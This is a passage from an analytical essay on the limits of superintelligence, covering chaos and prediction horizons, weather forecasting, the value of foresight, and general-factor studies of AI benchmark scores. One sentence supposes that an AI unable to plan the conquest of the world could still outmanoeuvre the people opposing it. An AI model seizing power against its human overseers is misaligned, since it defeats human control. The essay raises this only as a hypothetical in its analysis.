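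They also appeal to the difficulty of planning. Even simplified planning problems can become intractable in the worst case, so there is no reason to expect an agent to plan well in arbitrary environments with little computation. A specialist can avoid some of the worst cases because it handles a narrower range of goals and situations. Their favourite example is AlphaFold, which was a dramatic advance in predicting the shapes of proteins. They conclude that we shouldn't use the same AI to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry.

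That may be good engineering advice, but it compares a generalist with the best specialists, not with people.

Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a generalist might match the specialists if it contained specialised parts. Some models already send each query to the part of the network best suited to it. The paper rightly presents this as evidence for specialisation, but it is also a way for one system to be good at many things.

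Their proposed measure of progress gives even less support to the idea that intelligences can't be ranked. They would judge a system by how quickly it learns new skills, rather than by how many it already has. A machine that learned every important skill faster than people do would rank above us on that measure.

### LeCun and Hassabis

The paper followed a public disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis in December 2025. LeCun argued on a podcast that people overrate their own generality because they can't see what they are missing. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) quotes him saying "there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine". Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" (reported by The Decoder) and that brains are "in fact extremely general" (quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues). Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

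A simple count supports LeCun's claim about finite systems. Sixty yes-or-no facts can be combined in $2^{60}$ ways, or about $10^{18}$, so there are $2^{2^{60}}$ possible rules that take those facts and return a yes or a no. A memory of $10^{15}$ bits has $2^{10^{15}}$ states, so it can store only a tiny fraction of these rules. Adding memory barely changes this. However, nearly all the rules it cannot store are as patternless as most of the functions in the no-free-lunch theorems, and hardly anyone would want to learn them.

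Goldfeder and colleagues answer Hassabis that finite time and memory rule out most problems. They are right about people, who can extend their memory with notebooks but can't enlarge their brains. Their answer is weaker for future machines, because engineers can give a machine more time and memory.

### Budgets that grow

Genewein and colleagues, who work for or with Hassabis's company, set a high bar for superintelligence, measured against people. On virtually all tasks, a superintelligence would have to reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do the work at least ten times faster. The experts may use only the technology of 2010. Without some such restriction, people could in theory meet any standard by first building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer.

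This test is much harder than beating one person at most tasks. In the budget model, it is closer to beating the hundred specialists. Even so, Genewein and colleagues say that a superintelligence would face physical and mathematical limits.

They expect machines to approach this level partly through advantages that grow with computing power. A faster computer can run the same program in less time, and more memory lets it work with more information at once. Operators can copy a program along with everything it has learned, whereas a surgeon can't pass fifteen years of experience to a trainee overnight. Copies can also pool what they learn from different jobs, sometimes by averaging the changes that training makes to their internal settings. Faster computers also help people, but not in these ways.

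Machines have a lower ratio of computation to communication, as Lawrence defines it, which helps them coordinate. People's limited bandwidth may have made them good at reading one another, but it also makes large groups of them slow to coordinate. Genewein and colleagues point out that human organisations need layers of managers partly because communication is so slow, while an AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee.

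They estimate that the world's effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and faster chips, grows about tenfold a year. Each year, hardware improves about 1.5-fold, spending on it grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together multiply effective computing power by a little over 11. If one system's computing budget grew tenfold a year, the budget would rise from 4 to 10 in about five months.

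But this growth is spread over many systems and may not last, and Genewein and colleagues stress that their estimates are very uncertain. They report that today's models improve when given more time to work on a problem, but that the improvement levels off fairly soon. As models grow, moving data between chips can also take up a larger share of the computing time, so each new chip helps less. A larger computing budget therefore makes dominance over people possible but does not guarantee it.

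### One intelligence or many

Genewein and colleagues say that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of copies working in parallel. An AI system could also replay many lifetimes of experience to train a specialist, run as many copies as the work requires, and then halt them. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend building the strongest available specialists and combining them into larger systems where necessary. The two groups could therefore describe the same system differently, the first as a superintelligence and the second as a collection of specialists.

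Whether a system counts as one intelligence depends partly on why we are counting. A hospital can treat more illnesses than any of its doctors, and a patient who only wants to get well can judge the hospital as a whole. Similarly, someone who sends requests to a system and gets answers can treat everything that produces those answers as one policy.

Lawrence (2017) offers a stricter test, on which an entity able to share all its thoughts is arguably no longer distinct from those it shares them with. By this test, copies that exchange everything they learn are closer to being one mind than the hospital's staff are. Specialists that belonged to different owners and traded with one another would be many minds, even if the market as a whole produced superhuman results.

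Some philosophers also hold that a group can be an agent with beliefs and aims that its members lack. Genewein and colleagues mention this view, but they avoid having to distinguish individuals from groups by requiring a superintelligence to outperform large groups of people.

Combining specialists has its own drawbacks. Suppose a system contains both specialists from the budget model, each with a budget of 4, and a router that sends each request to one of them. If the router chose wrongly one time in twenty, success would fall from 0.98 to 0.93 on both tasks, and the system would do worse than each specialist on that specialist's own task. Making copies also helps little with a problem in which each step depends on the one before.

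Genewein and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which kinds of problems a group of AI systems can solve better than its individual members. At present, the specialists in such groups often differ only in their instructions, and most of the gain comes from working in parallel. If the specialists coordinated well enough, the combined system would outperform people even if no single specialist were a superintelligence.

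## How far ahead any system can predict

A system can have plenty of computing power and still not know what will happen next. Step 4 of the argument, that no system is clairvoyant, contradicts an idea Pierre-Simon Laplace described in 1814. He imagined an intelligence for which "nothing would be uncertain" because it knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could work through all this data.

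Four separate problems limit how far ahead an intelligence can predict. Tiny measurement errors can grow until they ruin a forecast. Some of the data it needs may not exist. There may be no quicker way to find out what a system will do than to work through every step. And the intelligence is part of the world it is trying to predict, so it can affect what it forecasts. Better instruments help with growing errors but not with this last problem.

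### Errors that double

Suppose a forecaster's errors double every two days, and she starts with an error a thousandth of the size she can tolerate. After 20 days, ten doublings have multiplied the error by 1,024, and the forecast is no longer useful. Her prediction horizon, the time beyond which errors are too large for the forecast to be useful, is therefore about 20 days. If errors double every $d$ days, the horizon is

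$$T = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{tolerable error}}{\text{initial error}}\right).$$

Instruments a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by only another 20 days. Forecasting 60 days ahead would require a starting error one-billionth of the tolerable size. AI Impacts points out that in a chaotic system like this one, the forecast range grows only logarithmically with the precision of measurement.

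*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) gives an example with no randomness at all. An object moves along a line once a second, and each new position is the square of the last one minus 1.9:

$$x_t = x_{t-1}^2 - 1.9.$$

If someone measures the starting position to within an angstrom, about the width of an atom, the forecast fails after 49 seconds. Measuring a million times more precisely extends it to only 74 seconds. The paper also tests a system of three bodies that attract one another by gravity. There, improving the accuracy from an angstrom to $10^{-35}$ metres, close to the paper's lower limit for measurable lengths, extends the forecast from about half an hour to just under three hours.

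In practice, physics stops the improvement much sooner. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the table's disks. Twelve bounces multiply it by $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, which turns an error the size of an atom into one of a couple of centimetres, as large as the disks. Measuring the position more precisely wouldn't help, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle would make the ball's velocity less certain, and the forecast would fail after a similar number of bounces. No player, however intelligent, can plan a shot through twelve bounces.

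Pinball is an extreme case. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because errors in the predicted orbits grow slowly. How far ahead a system can predict depends on what it is predicting, so intelligence has no single prediction horizon.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

The best-known prediction limit is for weather. In the 1960s, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, a pioneer of chaos theory, argued that nobody could predict the weather beyond some point, even in principle. Lab Manager's *Predictability Limit* reports on research that put this point at about two weeks on average. Forecasts of daily weather in the mid-latitudes were already reliable for nine or ten days, and the researchers thought new technology could add four or five more over the coming decades. The limit varies by region, and an entry on Encyclopedia.pub cites estimates of more than 20 days for the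 tropics.

Research with machine-learning models has reopened the question. These models learn from records of past weather, and researchers can calculate exactly how a small change in a model's starting conditions would change its forecast. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used this method to adjust the recorded state of the atmosphere until the forecast from Google's GraphCast matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. The adjustments cut the average error at ten days by 86 percent, and the forecasts remained skilful for more than 30 days. In a later talk, *Exploring the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with Machine Learning Models*, Hakim (2025) put the limit at 35 days or more.

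Vonich and Hakim could make the adjustments only after they knew how the weather had turned out, so these were not real forecasts. In *30-day forecast?*, a news story for *Science*, Voosen (2025) points out that the method has been tried only on historical data and reports that experts are cautious. Hakim calls the benefit for forecasting "less clear".

The adjustments might also be compensating for GraphCast's own faults rather than correcting errors in the weather record. Vonich and Hakim tested this by running a different model, Pangu-Weather, from the adjusted starting conditions. Its error fell too, but by at most 21 percent, so much of the gain seems to be specific to GraphCast. If small disturbances grow more slowly in GraphCast than in the real atmosphere, the model will also make the weather look more predictable than it is.

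*Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks? (2026)* adds that models that stay stable over long runs produce distinct sequences of weather that depend on the starting conditions, rather than just repeating typical patterns. But a sequence that depends on today's weather may still not match the weather next month.

This work gives some reason to doubt that the limit is two weeks, but none to think that the limit will disappear. Even if the true limit is five weeks, a superintelligence still can't predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year.

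### Data that nobody has

Chaos makes small errors matter, but a forecaster may also be missing most of the facts. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, by the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski, discusses gaps that collecting more of the same data can't fill. In an American election poll from May 2024, 54.4 percent of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 percent of those contacted had responded. If every non-respondent opposed him, his support would be 0.7 percent. If they all supported him, it would be 99.4 percent. Contacting ten times as many people would not narrow this range if the same share responded.

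Pollsters usually produce a single estimate by assuming that the people who didn't respond resemble those who did. A more cautious pollster might assume only that support for Trump differs by at most ten percentage points between the two groups, which puts his overall support between about 44 and 64 percent. The poll can't show whether either assumption is true.

Some data can't exist. A patient who took one drug will never find out how she would have done that week on another. Randomised trials work around this by comparing similar groups, but in real trials some patients drop out or don't take their assigned drug.

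Dominitz and Manski see no sign that today's machine learning will be better than people at finding credible assumptions. The published methods they found mostly replace missing data with invented values, on the assumption that the missing cases resemble the observed ones. They acknowledge that some future kind of AI might do better in ways we can't yet imagine.

People have no advantage over machines under their argument, since we have the same gaps in our data and, they say, often fill them just as badly. They also say that a different type of data can help where more of the same doesn't. For example, a pollster can follow up some of the people who didn't respond, and a machine that detected the problem could do the same.

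### Computation without a shortcut

Even a forecaster with perfect data may have to do an enormous amount of computation. Stephen Wolfram studies cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells where a fixed rule sets the colour of each new cell based on the cell above it and that cell's neighbours. Some rules, such as rule 30, produce very irregular patterns from a single black cell. We know the starting row and the rule exactly, so no measurement error can grow, but nobody has found a way to get the middle cell of the millionth row with much less computation than running the rule.

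In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram argues that computational irreducibility limits how far ahead any system can predict. He believes that the computations in nature, human brains and AI systems are all at most equivalent in sophistication. If so, no intelligence can surpass all others by computing in a more sophisticated way, and none can reliably work out what a system will do faster than the system does it. He also says that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility, aspects that we can predict with little effort. Science mostly deals with these, and AI may help find more of them.

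Wolfram trained a neural network on 32 million examples of one automaton's behaviour and had it predict the next 64 steps in new cases. It predicted simple patterns well, but with complicated ones it often got the general appearance right and the details wrong. The network was fairly small, with about 800,000 adjustable numbers, so its failure is weak evidence about what a much larger one could do. Wolfram's belief that all these computations are equivalent is also an unproven hypothesis.

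Even if he is right, a predictor can take the same steps faster than the system it is predicting. Weather centres already calculate the next ten days of weather in far less than ten days. A machine that takes the steps a million times faster than the system would not be greatly limited by being unable to skip them, and it would still predict further ahead than a slower machine.

A system may not need an exact answer. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour of a set of cities. In the worst case, finding an exact answer becomes infeasible as the number of cities grows. Yet programs have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible length.

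### Predictors that predict each other

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If a traffic app tells every driver that the bridge is empty, the bridge soon fills up. The app's designers can sometimes allow for this by finding a forecast that will still be true after everyone hears it. But if a driver is determined to do the opposite of whatever the app predicts he will do, no prediction he hears about himself will be right.

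David Wolpert proved a general result of this kind in *Physical limits of inference* (2008). He considers devices that people can set up to answer different yes-or-no questions about the world. No such device can answer every question correctly, because one possible question is whether its own answer will be "no", and either answer would be wrong. The proof doesn't depend on the laws of physics, so it applies to Laplace's intelligence even in a universe without chaos or chance.

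Now take two devices. One has to give the same answer as the other, and the other has to say whether the first will answer "no". If we write $A_1$ and $A_2$ for their answers, both are right only if

$$A_1 = A_2 \quad\text{and}\quad A_2 = \text{not } A_1,$$

which is impossible. Provided that people can set the devices up independently, the two can't both be infallible predictors of each other. Wolpert also defines a stronger kind of device, a counterpart of the universal computer that can run any program, and shows that no universe can contain more than one of these.

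This result gives little support to the claim that there must be many intelligences. It rules out two such predictors in one universe but not a single one, though even that one couldn't predict everything. The theorems also concern only infallible prediction, so a device could fail on questions designed to trip it up and still be right about nearly everything people want to know.

### Limits in the DeepMind report

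Genewein and colleagues list further limits on any superintelligence, which they describe as neither all-knowing nor all-powerful.

| Kind of limit | Examples |
|---|---|
| Physics | No signal travels faster than light, erasing information costs energy, and a finite space with finite energy holds only so much information |
| Time | Some experiments on weather, organisms or societies have to run at their own pace because no simulation is good enough |
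| Handling matter | Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible in practice |
| Ignorance | Measurements have finite precision, and nobody knows everything about the present |
| Complexity | Some problems need far too much computation, at least in the worst case |
| Logic | No program can decide whether every other program will eventually stop, and some true statements have no proof in a given system |

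The table shows one half of step 5, that no system is omnipotent, but it shows much less about what a machine could do. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it's hard to infer from these limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate. The limits on computation are often worst-case limits, and approximate solutions can do well with much less computation.

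### What clairvoyance is worth

How much any of this matters depends on the goal. The value of clairvoyance is the expected utility of choosing after learning the outcome, minus the expected utility of the best choice made beforehand:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_a U(a,s)\Big] \;-\; \max_a\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[U(a,s)\big],$$

where $a$ is an action, $s$ is an outcome and $U$ says how good each combination is.

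Suppose the probability of rain is 0.3. Carrying an umbrella is a slight nuisance but keeps a walker dry, so it yields 80 in any weather. Going without yields 100 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, for an average of 70. The best choice in advance is therefore the umbrella, with 80. A clairvoyant walker would take it only on wet days and would average

$$0.7 \times 100 + 0.3 \times 80 = 94.$$

Clairvoyance is worth 14 to her. Another walker doesn't much mind getting wet, so a soaking still yields him 70. He leaves his umbrella at home because going without it averages 91. With clairvoyance he would also average 94, a gain of only 3. The weather is equally uncertain for both walkers, but clairvoyance is worth less to him because he cares less about getting wet.

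An imperfect forecast can give a system most of the benefit of a perfect one, at least in a choice as simple as this. If a forecast is right nine times out of ten, on wet and dry days alike, the first walker does best to follow it. She then averages 90.2, a gain of 10.2 out of the possible 14.

For some goals, predicting slightly further ahead decides whether the system succeeds. A gambler who bets everything on one spin of a roulette wheel would win by foreseeing where the ball will land. Someone who wants to prove a theorem hardly needs to know the future.

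### Lawrence on saturation

Lawrence drew a stronger conclusion from uncertainty in his 2016 discussion of Bostrom's book. He thought intelligence will saturate, as precision engineering does. People built machine tools that could make better machine tools, and these soon surpassed what people could do by hand, but no lathe will ever cut with infinite precision. A model has to simplify the world, the resulting errors accumulate, and beyond some point the future is too uncertain for more computing power to help. Reducing the uncertainty in a model takes exponentially more computation.

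Lawrence also complained that Bostrom hardly mentions uncertainty, which makes a superintelligence seem unnaturally confident about its plans. That is a reasonable criticism of how people imagine such a machine. But saturation alone doesn't show how good the machine could be, and Lawrence suspected that the limit was far above human ability.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) replies directly to Lawrence. He accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think that people are close to them. His best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by a certain date. The best of them, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, predicted more accurately than professional intelligence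 analysts with access to classified data.

The tournament used Brier scores, which measure the squared difference between a forecast and what happened. On the tournament's scale, 0 is perfect and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.5. In the first year, the superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters' score had fallen to 0.07. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away.

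That horizon is three times as long, and Sotala points out that the superforecasters can't have considered vastly more factors to reach it, since some spent only a few hours a day on a large number of questions. So at least within this range, predicting further ahead didn't require exponentially more thinking. He expects machines to go beyond this because people can keep only about three causes in mind when they imagine how events will unfold, while computer models already handle thousands of variables.

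However, nearly all of this concerns the next year or so. Sotala also describes an earlier study by Tetlock, in which experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded from that study that such forecasting is impossible. They pointed out that if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have been very different, in ways nobody could have predicted. Lawrence and Sotala may therefore both be right, Lawrence about forecasts over decades and Sotala about forecasts over months.

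### Machines against human forecasters

Language models now make this kind of forecast too. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has models and people estimate the probabilities of events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have read the answers during training. Its Brier scores run from 0 to 1, rather than 0 to 2 as in Tetlock's tournament, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty.

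In October 2025, the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The best models were already more accurate than the general public. Extrapolating from the trend in the models' scores, the institute expected them to match superforecasters around the end of 2026, with a wide margin of error.

This is some evidence against human forecasters having a special advantage, but people's narrow lead doesn't show how much better forecasts could be. The superforecasters' score may be close to the best possible on some of these questions and far from it on others. As with the weather, we can only find out which if forecasts improve further.

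### Steering, reacting and hedging

Sotala's main reply to Lawrence is that an intelligent system doesn't need a master plan. Real experts recognise the situation they're in and respond to it, rather than planning for every contingency in advance as geniuses do in fiction. A good chess player can't work out a win from the first move but still beats a novice, because she deals better with each position. Similarly, an AI that couldn't plan the conquest of the world from the start might still adapt to events faster than the people opposing it.

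If errors double every two days, a forecaster who can't intervene will see them grow about a thousandfold over 20 days. Someone who can observe the system every two days and put it back on course has to deal with only one doubling at a time. Similarly, a person balancing a broom on her hand can't predict where it will be in a minute, but she can keep it upright by making small corrections.

People can also avoid the parts of a problem they can't predict. A reader of the AI Impacts essay remarked that expert pinball players try to keep the ball where they can control it and out of the more chaotic parts of the table. Gwern cites warehouse robots, which may be worse than people at navigating. Their owners put lines or barcodes on the floor so that the robots can always determine their location.

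Other readers of the same essay pointed out that steering has limits too. A chaotic system soon drifts off course when nobody is correcting it, and a rival with quicker reactions can cancel out a small push. Steering also requires time to make corrections. A doctor who has to choose one of two emergency treatments may not get a chance to try the other, so she has to rely on her forecast. The same difference between forgiving and unforgiving environments mattered for AIXI.

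When it's too late to correct a choice, it may still be possible to hedge. Dominitz and Manski describe one method, choosing the action with the smallest worst-case regret, which both walkers can use without knowing the probability of rain. The first walker loses at most 20 by carrying an umbrella, if it stays dry, and at most 80 by going without, if it rains, so she takes the umbrella. For the second walker, the figures are 20 and 10, so he doesn't.

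### Small differences in foresight

A limit on prediction that applies to every system can still be far above what people achieve. AI Impacts gives two reasons why a machine might not be able to do a task much better than people. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that neither people nor machines can do it well, like predicting a pinball's path through twelve bounces. AI Impacts thinks there are undoubtedly many tasks in between.

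*Limits of the Technological Singularity* concludes that superintelligent machines may be only slightly better than people at planning, because an exponential gain in knowledge may bring only a linear gain in foresight. It supports this with an experiment on the chess program Stockfish. The experiment used a very long search to decide which moves were best. Stockfish was as likely to pick one of those moves after looking at about 8 million positions as after looking at about a billion.

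But the same paper mentions that AlphaZero, which plays chess with a neural network, decisively beat Stockfish, so a better method achieved what extra searching had not. The paper also accepts that small gains can matter a lot. It estimates that a player who finds a better move than her opponent 5 percent of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60 to 70 percent of the games. A machine that could predict the stock market five seconds ahead of its rivals could dominate trading.

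Gwern makes a similar point about hard computational problems. A machine that competes with people doesn't have to solve them perfectly, because people can't either. It only needs better shortcuts than ours, and small advantages can add up over many decisions. Likewise, a forecaster who can predict 25 days ahead will usually beat one who can predict only 20 when the outcome depends on days 21 to 25.

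## Whether abilities rise together in people and in AI systems

The mathematical limits on computation and foresight don't determine whether abilities rise together. A system that gets better at chess might get no better at writing, with every field having its own specialist, or systems that are good at some tasks might tend to be good at nearly all of them. The claim in step 5 that there are many intelligences matters much more in the first case. We can only find out which case is closer to our world by giving many people or machines many tests and checking whether their scores rise together.

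If they do, a single statistical dimension accounts for much of the variation in scores. Psychologists call it a general factor.

### Six systems and three tests

Here are some invented scores for six AI systems.

| System | Year | Maths | Writing | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2020 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 2020 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| C | 2020 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| D | 2025 | 70 | 90 | 60 |
| E | 2025 | 80 | 80 | 30 |
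| F | 2025 | 90 | 70 | 60 |

A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise in perfect step, 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means one falls steadily as the other rises. Setting aside the drawing test for now, the correlation between maths and writing is 0.86.

Principal component analysis turns correlations like this into a general factor. It puts the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its spread. It then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from system to system, which is the first component. If there are $K$ tests and every pair has the same positive correlation $r$, the first component's share of the total variance is

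$$\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}.$$

When two tests have a correlation of 0.86, the first principal component accounts for 93 percent of their total variation. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would account for 50 percent, the same as either test alone. Factor analysis is similar to principal component analysis, but it separates the variation the tests share from the variation specific to each.

The result depends on which tests we choose. The drawing scores don't correlate with the other two tests, so including them cuts the first component's share to 62 percent. Ten maths tests would produce a very strong factor, but we would learn little from it about anything except maths.

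Whether abilities rise together also depends on which systems are tested. Among the three systems from 2020, a system that scores ten points higher in maths scores ten points lower in writing. The same is true of the three from 2025, so the correlation within each group is −1. A strong general factor can therefore coexist with a perfect trade-off among systems of the same generation, just as people who must choose between two expenses can spend more on both when their budget grows.

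The factor describes how these systems differ from one another, but not how good any of them is. If the writing test had been harder and every system had scored nine points lower, the correlations would be the same, and so would the factor.

### People and other animals

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called g, was responsible. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the evidence since then. Scores on different mental tests nearly always correlate positively, and a single component typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in scores. General factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate with one another above 0.95. These factors also help predict how people do at school and work.

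None of this proves that the brain has one general ability. Suppose the mind has a thousand small abilities and each test draws on a few hundred of them. Any two tests will then share some abilities, so their scores will correlate even though no single ability is general. Godfrey Thomson proposed this kind of explanation in 1916. Another theory is that abilities help one another develop. For example, a child who reads well can learn more history.

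Whichever explanation is right, the human evidence counts against the idea that being good at one mental task usually means being bad at another. If trade-offs of the kind Hoel describes accounted for most of the differences between people, the correlations would be negative. But comparing people doesn't show what happens when one person's abilities change. Even if good chess players tend to be good pianists, someone who gave up the piano for chess would get worse at the piano.

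Krakauer mentions evidence of a general factor in mice too. That factor lets researchers compare mice with each other, but it doesn't put mice and octopuses on one scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that many species have striking abilities suited to their own way of life and do badly at tasks that matter less for their survival. So Kelly can be right that species don't form a ladder, even if individuals within a species differ along one main dimension.

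Chilson and Schwitzgebel also claim, citing the psychologist Howard Gardner, that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in humans. That is hard to reconcile with test results since Spearman. Their point about what the tests leave out is stronger. Recognising objects in a cluttered room and grasping things with five fingers both take a lot of intelligence, and it isn't clear that either belongs with solving verbal puzzles.

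### One dominant factor in AI scores

Researchers have applied the same methods to AI by treating models as the test-takers and standard AI benchmarks as the tests. In *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-Like Capabilities in Large Language Models*, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) found a strong general factor among 591 models.

Newer models show the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single factor in the scores of 156 models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard from July 2026 on which 96 configurations had scores for all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model with a particular reasoning setting, so one model can appear more than once. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found one factor across six areas of creative work, and the factor was about as strong without the storytelling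 tests.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas | 82% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

All of these shares are higher than the typical human figure, although the studies used different models, tests and methods. Zhu's twelve benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.79, for which the formula gives a share of about 81 percent, close to Zhu's result.

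Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks progress in AI, found a weaker factor. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variance. The analysis used only benchmarks from 2023 onwards and estimated missing scores from those of similar models. Even so, Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between different benchmarks' rankings of models. The median is 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as maths and coding, not far below the 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category.

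This agreement is why Epoch AI publishes a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines 39 benchmarks, and a curve fitted to each one gives the expected score at any index value. A model's index value usually predicts its actual scores well, which would be unlikely if the benchmarks measured unrelated abilities.

Researchers don't agree on how many smaller factors to count. Zhu cites one earlier study that found three factors among 29 models and another that found eight among 60. The count depends partly on the rule for keeping factors. Parallel analysis, a strict method, keeps only factors larger than those that usually turn up in random data. On Zhu's leaderboard, the second component had a size of 0.91, below the threshold of 1.57, so only the first passed.

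Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks with several steps, which makes them especially relevant to Bostrom's "domains of interest". They did not form a separate factor. When Zhu predicted each of them from the other eleven benchmarks, a simple average accounted for 77 percent of the variance, and three factors accounted for 81 percent. The average therefore misses a little of the structure in the models' scores on these tasks. However, another family of prediction methods did better with the average than with the factors. Zhu cautions that these results do not show whether benchmark scores predict performance in real jobs.

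### Why the scores rise together

In the invented table, the whole factor came from the gap between 2020 and 2025. Real models have also improved over time, so part of their general factor may reflect only their release dates. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variation in models' scores on the factor. Removing the effect of date lowered the factor's share of the tests' common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, though the margin of error was wide enough to include no drop.

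Krakauer's analysis suggests the same thing. With the trend over time removed, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent, but every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively. So the factor reflects more than newer models outperforming older ones.

Model size is part of the explanation. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 openly available models on six benchmarks. They found a strong general factor and smaller factors specific to each benchmark. The general factor rose steeply with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and this relationship was much more stable than the one between size and the specific factors. This fits the budget model, in which a larger generalist can beat a smaller one at everything.

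Training is probably another part of the explanation. Krakauer notes that models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that developers optimise them for known benchmarks. Neither has a close parallel in the human studies.

Epoch describes two possible reasons one factor dominates. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines performance on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes their models better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

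Epoch finds some evidence for the contingent world in the second component of its analysis. Models that scored high on this component tended to do well at tasks that involve operating a computer through many steps, and badly at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5 was at the other end. Anthropic had concentrated on coding of this kind, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced maths.

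The second component was only borderline significant, so this is weak evidence. Epoch gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, which would make less sense if one kind of training improved everything. But developers might still spend this way if specialised training also helped with other tasks.

The contingent world fits step 5 better, because a model there is a collection of separate abilities. But such a model can still be good at everything. Epoch sees no limit in principle to how many tasks developers can include in training, and expects broad improvement to continue as long as there is enough money and growth to pay for it. A contingent world would therefore make superintelligence more expensive, but wouldn't rule it out.

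### Signs of specialisation

Krakauer thinks the general factor has already peaked. Among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component accounted for 92 percent of the variance on five benchmarks. Among seven models from the following six months, it accounted for 77 percent. He attributes the fall to developers trying different designs after a period when everyone just built larger models. That may be right, but he admits his samples are small, and two groups of seven can easily differ by chance. Correlations can also fall when models score close to full marks on a benchmark, because little variation remains.

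He also looked for specialisation by removing the first component, which represents the general factor, from the scores. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were then negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that once the general factor is removed, capability in one area trades off against capability in another.

Much of this result comes from the arithmetic. Removing the first component is roughly like subtracting each model's own average from its scores. Whatever is left has to be above zero on some tests and below zero on others. With five tests that contribute about equally, the remaining correlations will average about

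$$-\frac{1}{5-1} = -0.25,$$

whether or not the models face any trade-off. Krakauer's average is almost exactly what we would expect from the method alone.

Competition maths still correlated positively with graduate-level science questions, as did school arithmetic with writing short programs. Models may therefore specialise somewhat in hard reasoning or in routine execution, but 19 models are too few to be confident of that.

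Hardy and colleagues found signs of a trade-off in their much larger sample. Training models to follow instructions greatly improved their scores on IFEval, which tests that skill, beyond what their general ability predicted. It also seemed to make them worse at MuSR, a test of less formal reasoning. The gain was very consistent across repeated analyses, but the loss was less so. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found that a general factor accounts for much less of the variation on these two tests, and on maths, than on broad tests that mix many subjects.

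### When the ranking changes

A leaderboard can be fairly good at separating strong models from weak ones but unreliable for identifying the best. When Hardy and colleagues ranked their models by the general factor instead of the usual average, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the original, but only one model from the original top 1 percent stayed there.

The leading models of September 2026 also ranked differently on different tests. In OpenAI's own table for the launch of GPT-6 Astra, the model trailed Claude Fable 5.1 with tools allowed on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. But OpenAI claimed that Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 in coding. If both results are right, neither model is better than the other at everything.

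Sometimes the ranking of models depends on how they have to answer. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models abstract puzzles with a missing pattern to work out. When the models chose from eight options, Grok 4 Fast scored 69 percent and GPT-5 scored 54 percent. When they had to write out the answers to the same puzzles, Grok lost its lead, scoring 55.5 percent to GPT-5's 60.5 percent, though this second gap is small enough to be chance. Grok had its reasoning mode switched off.

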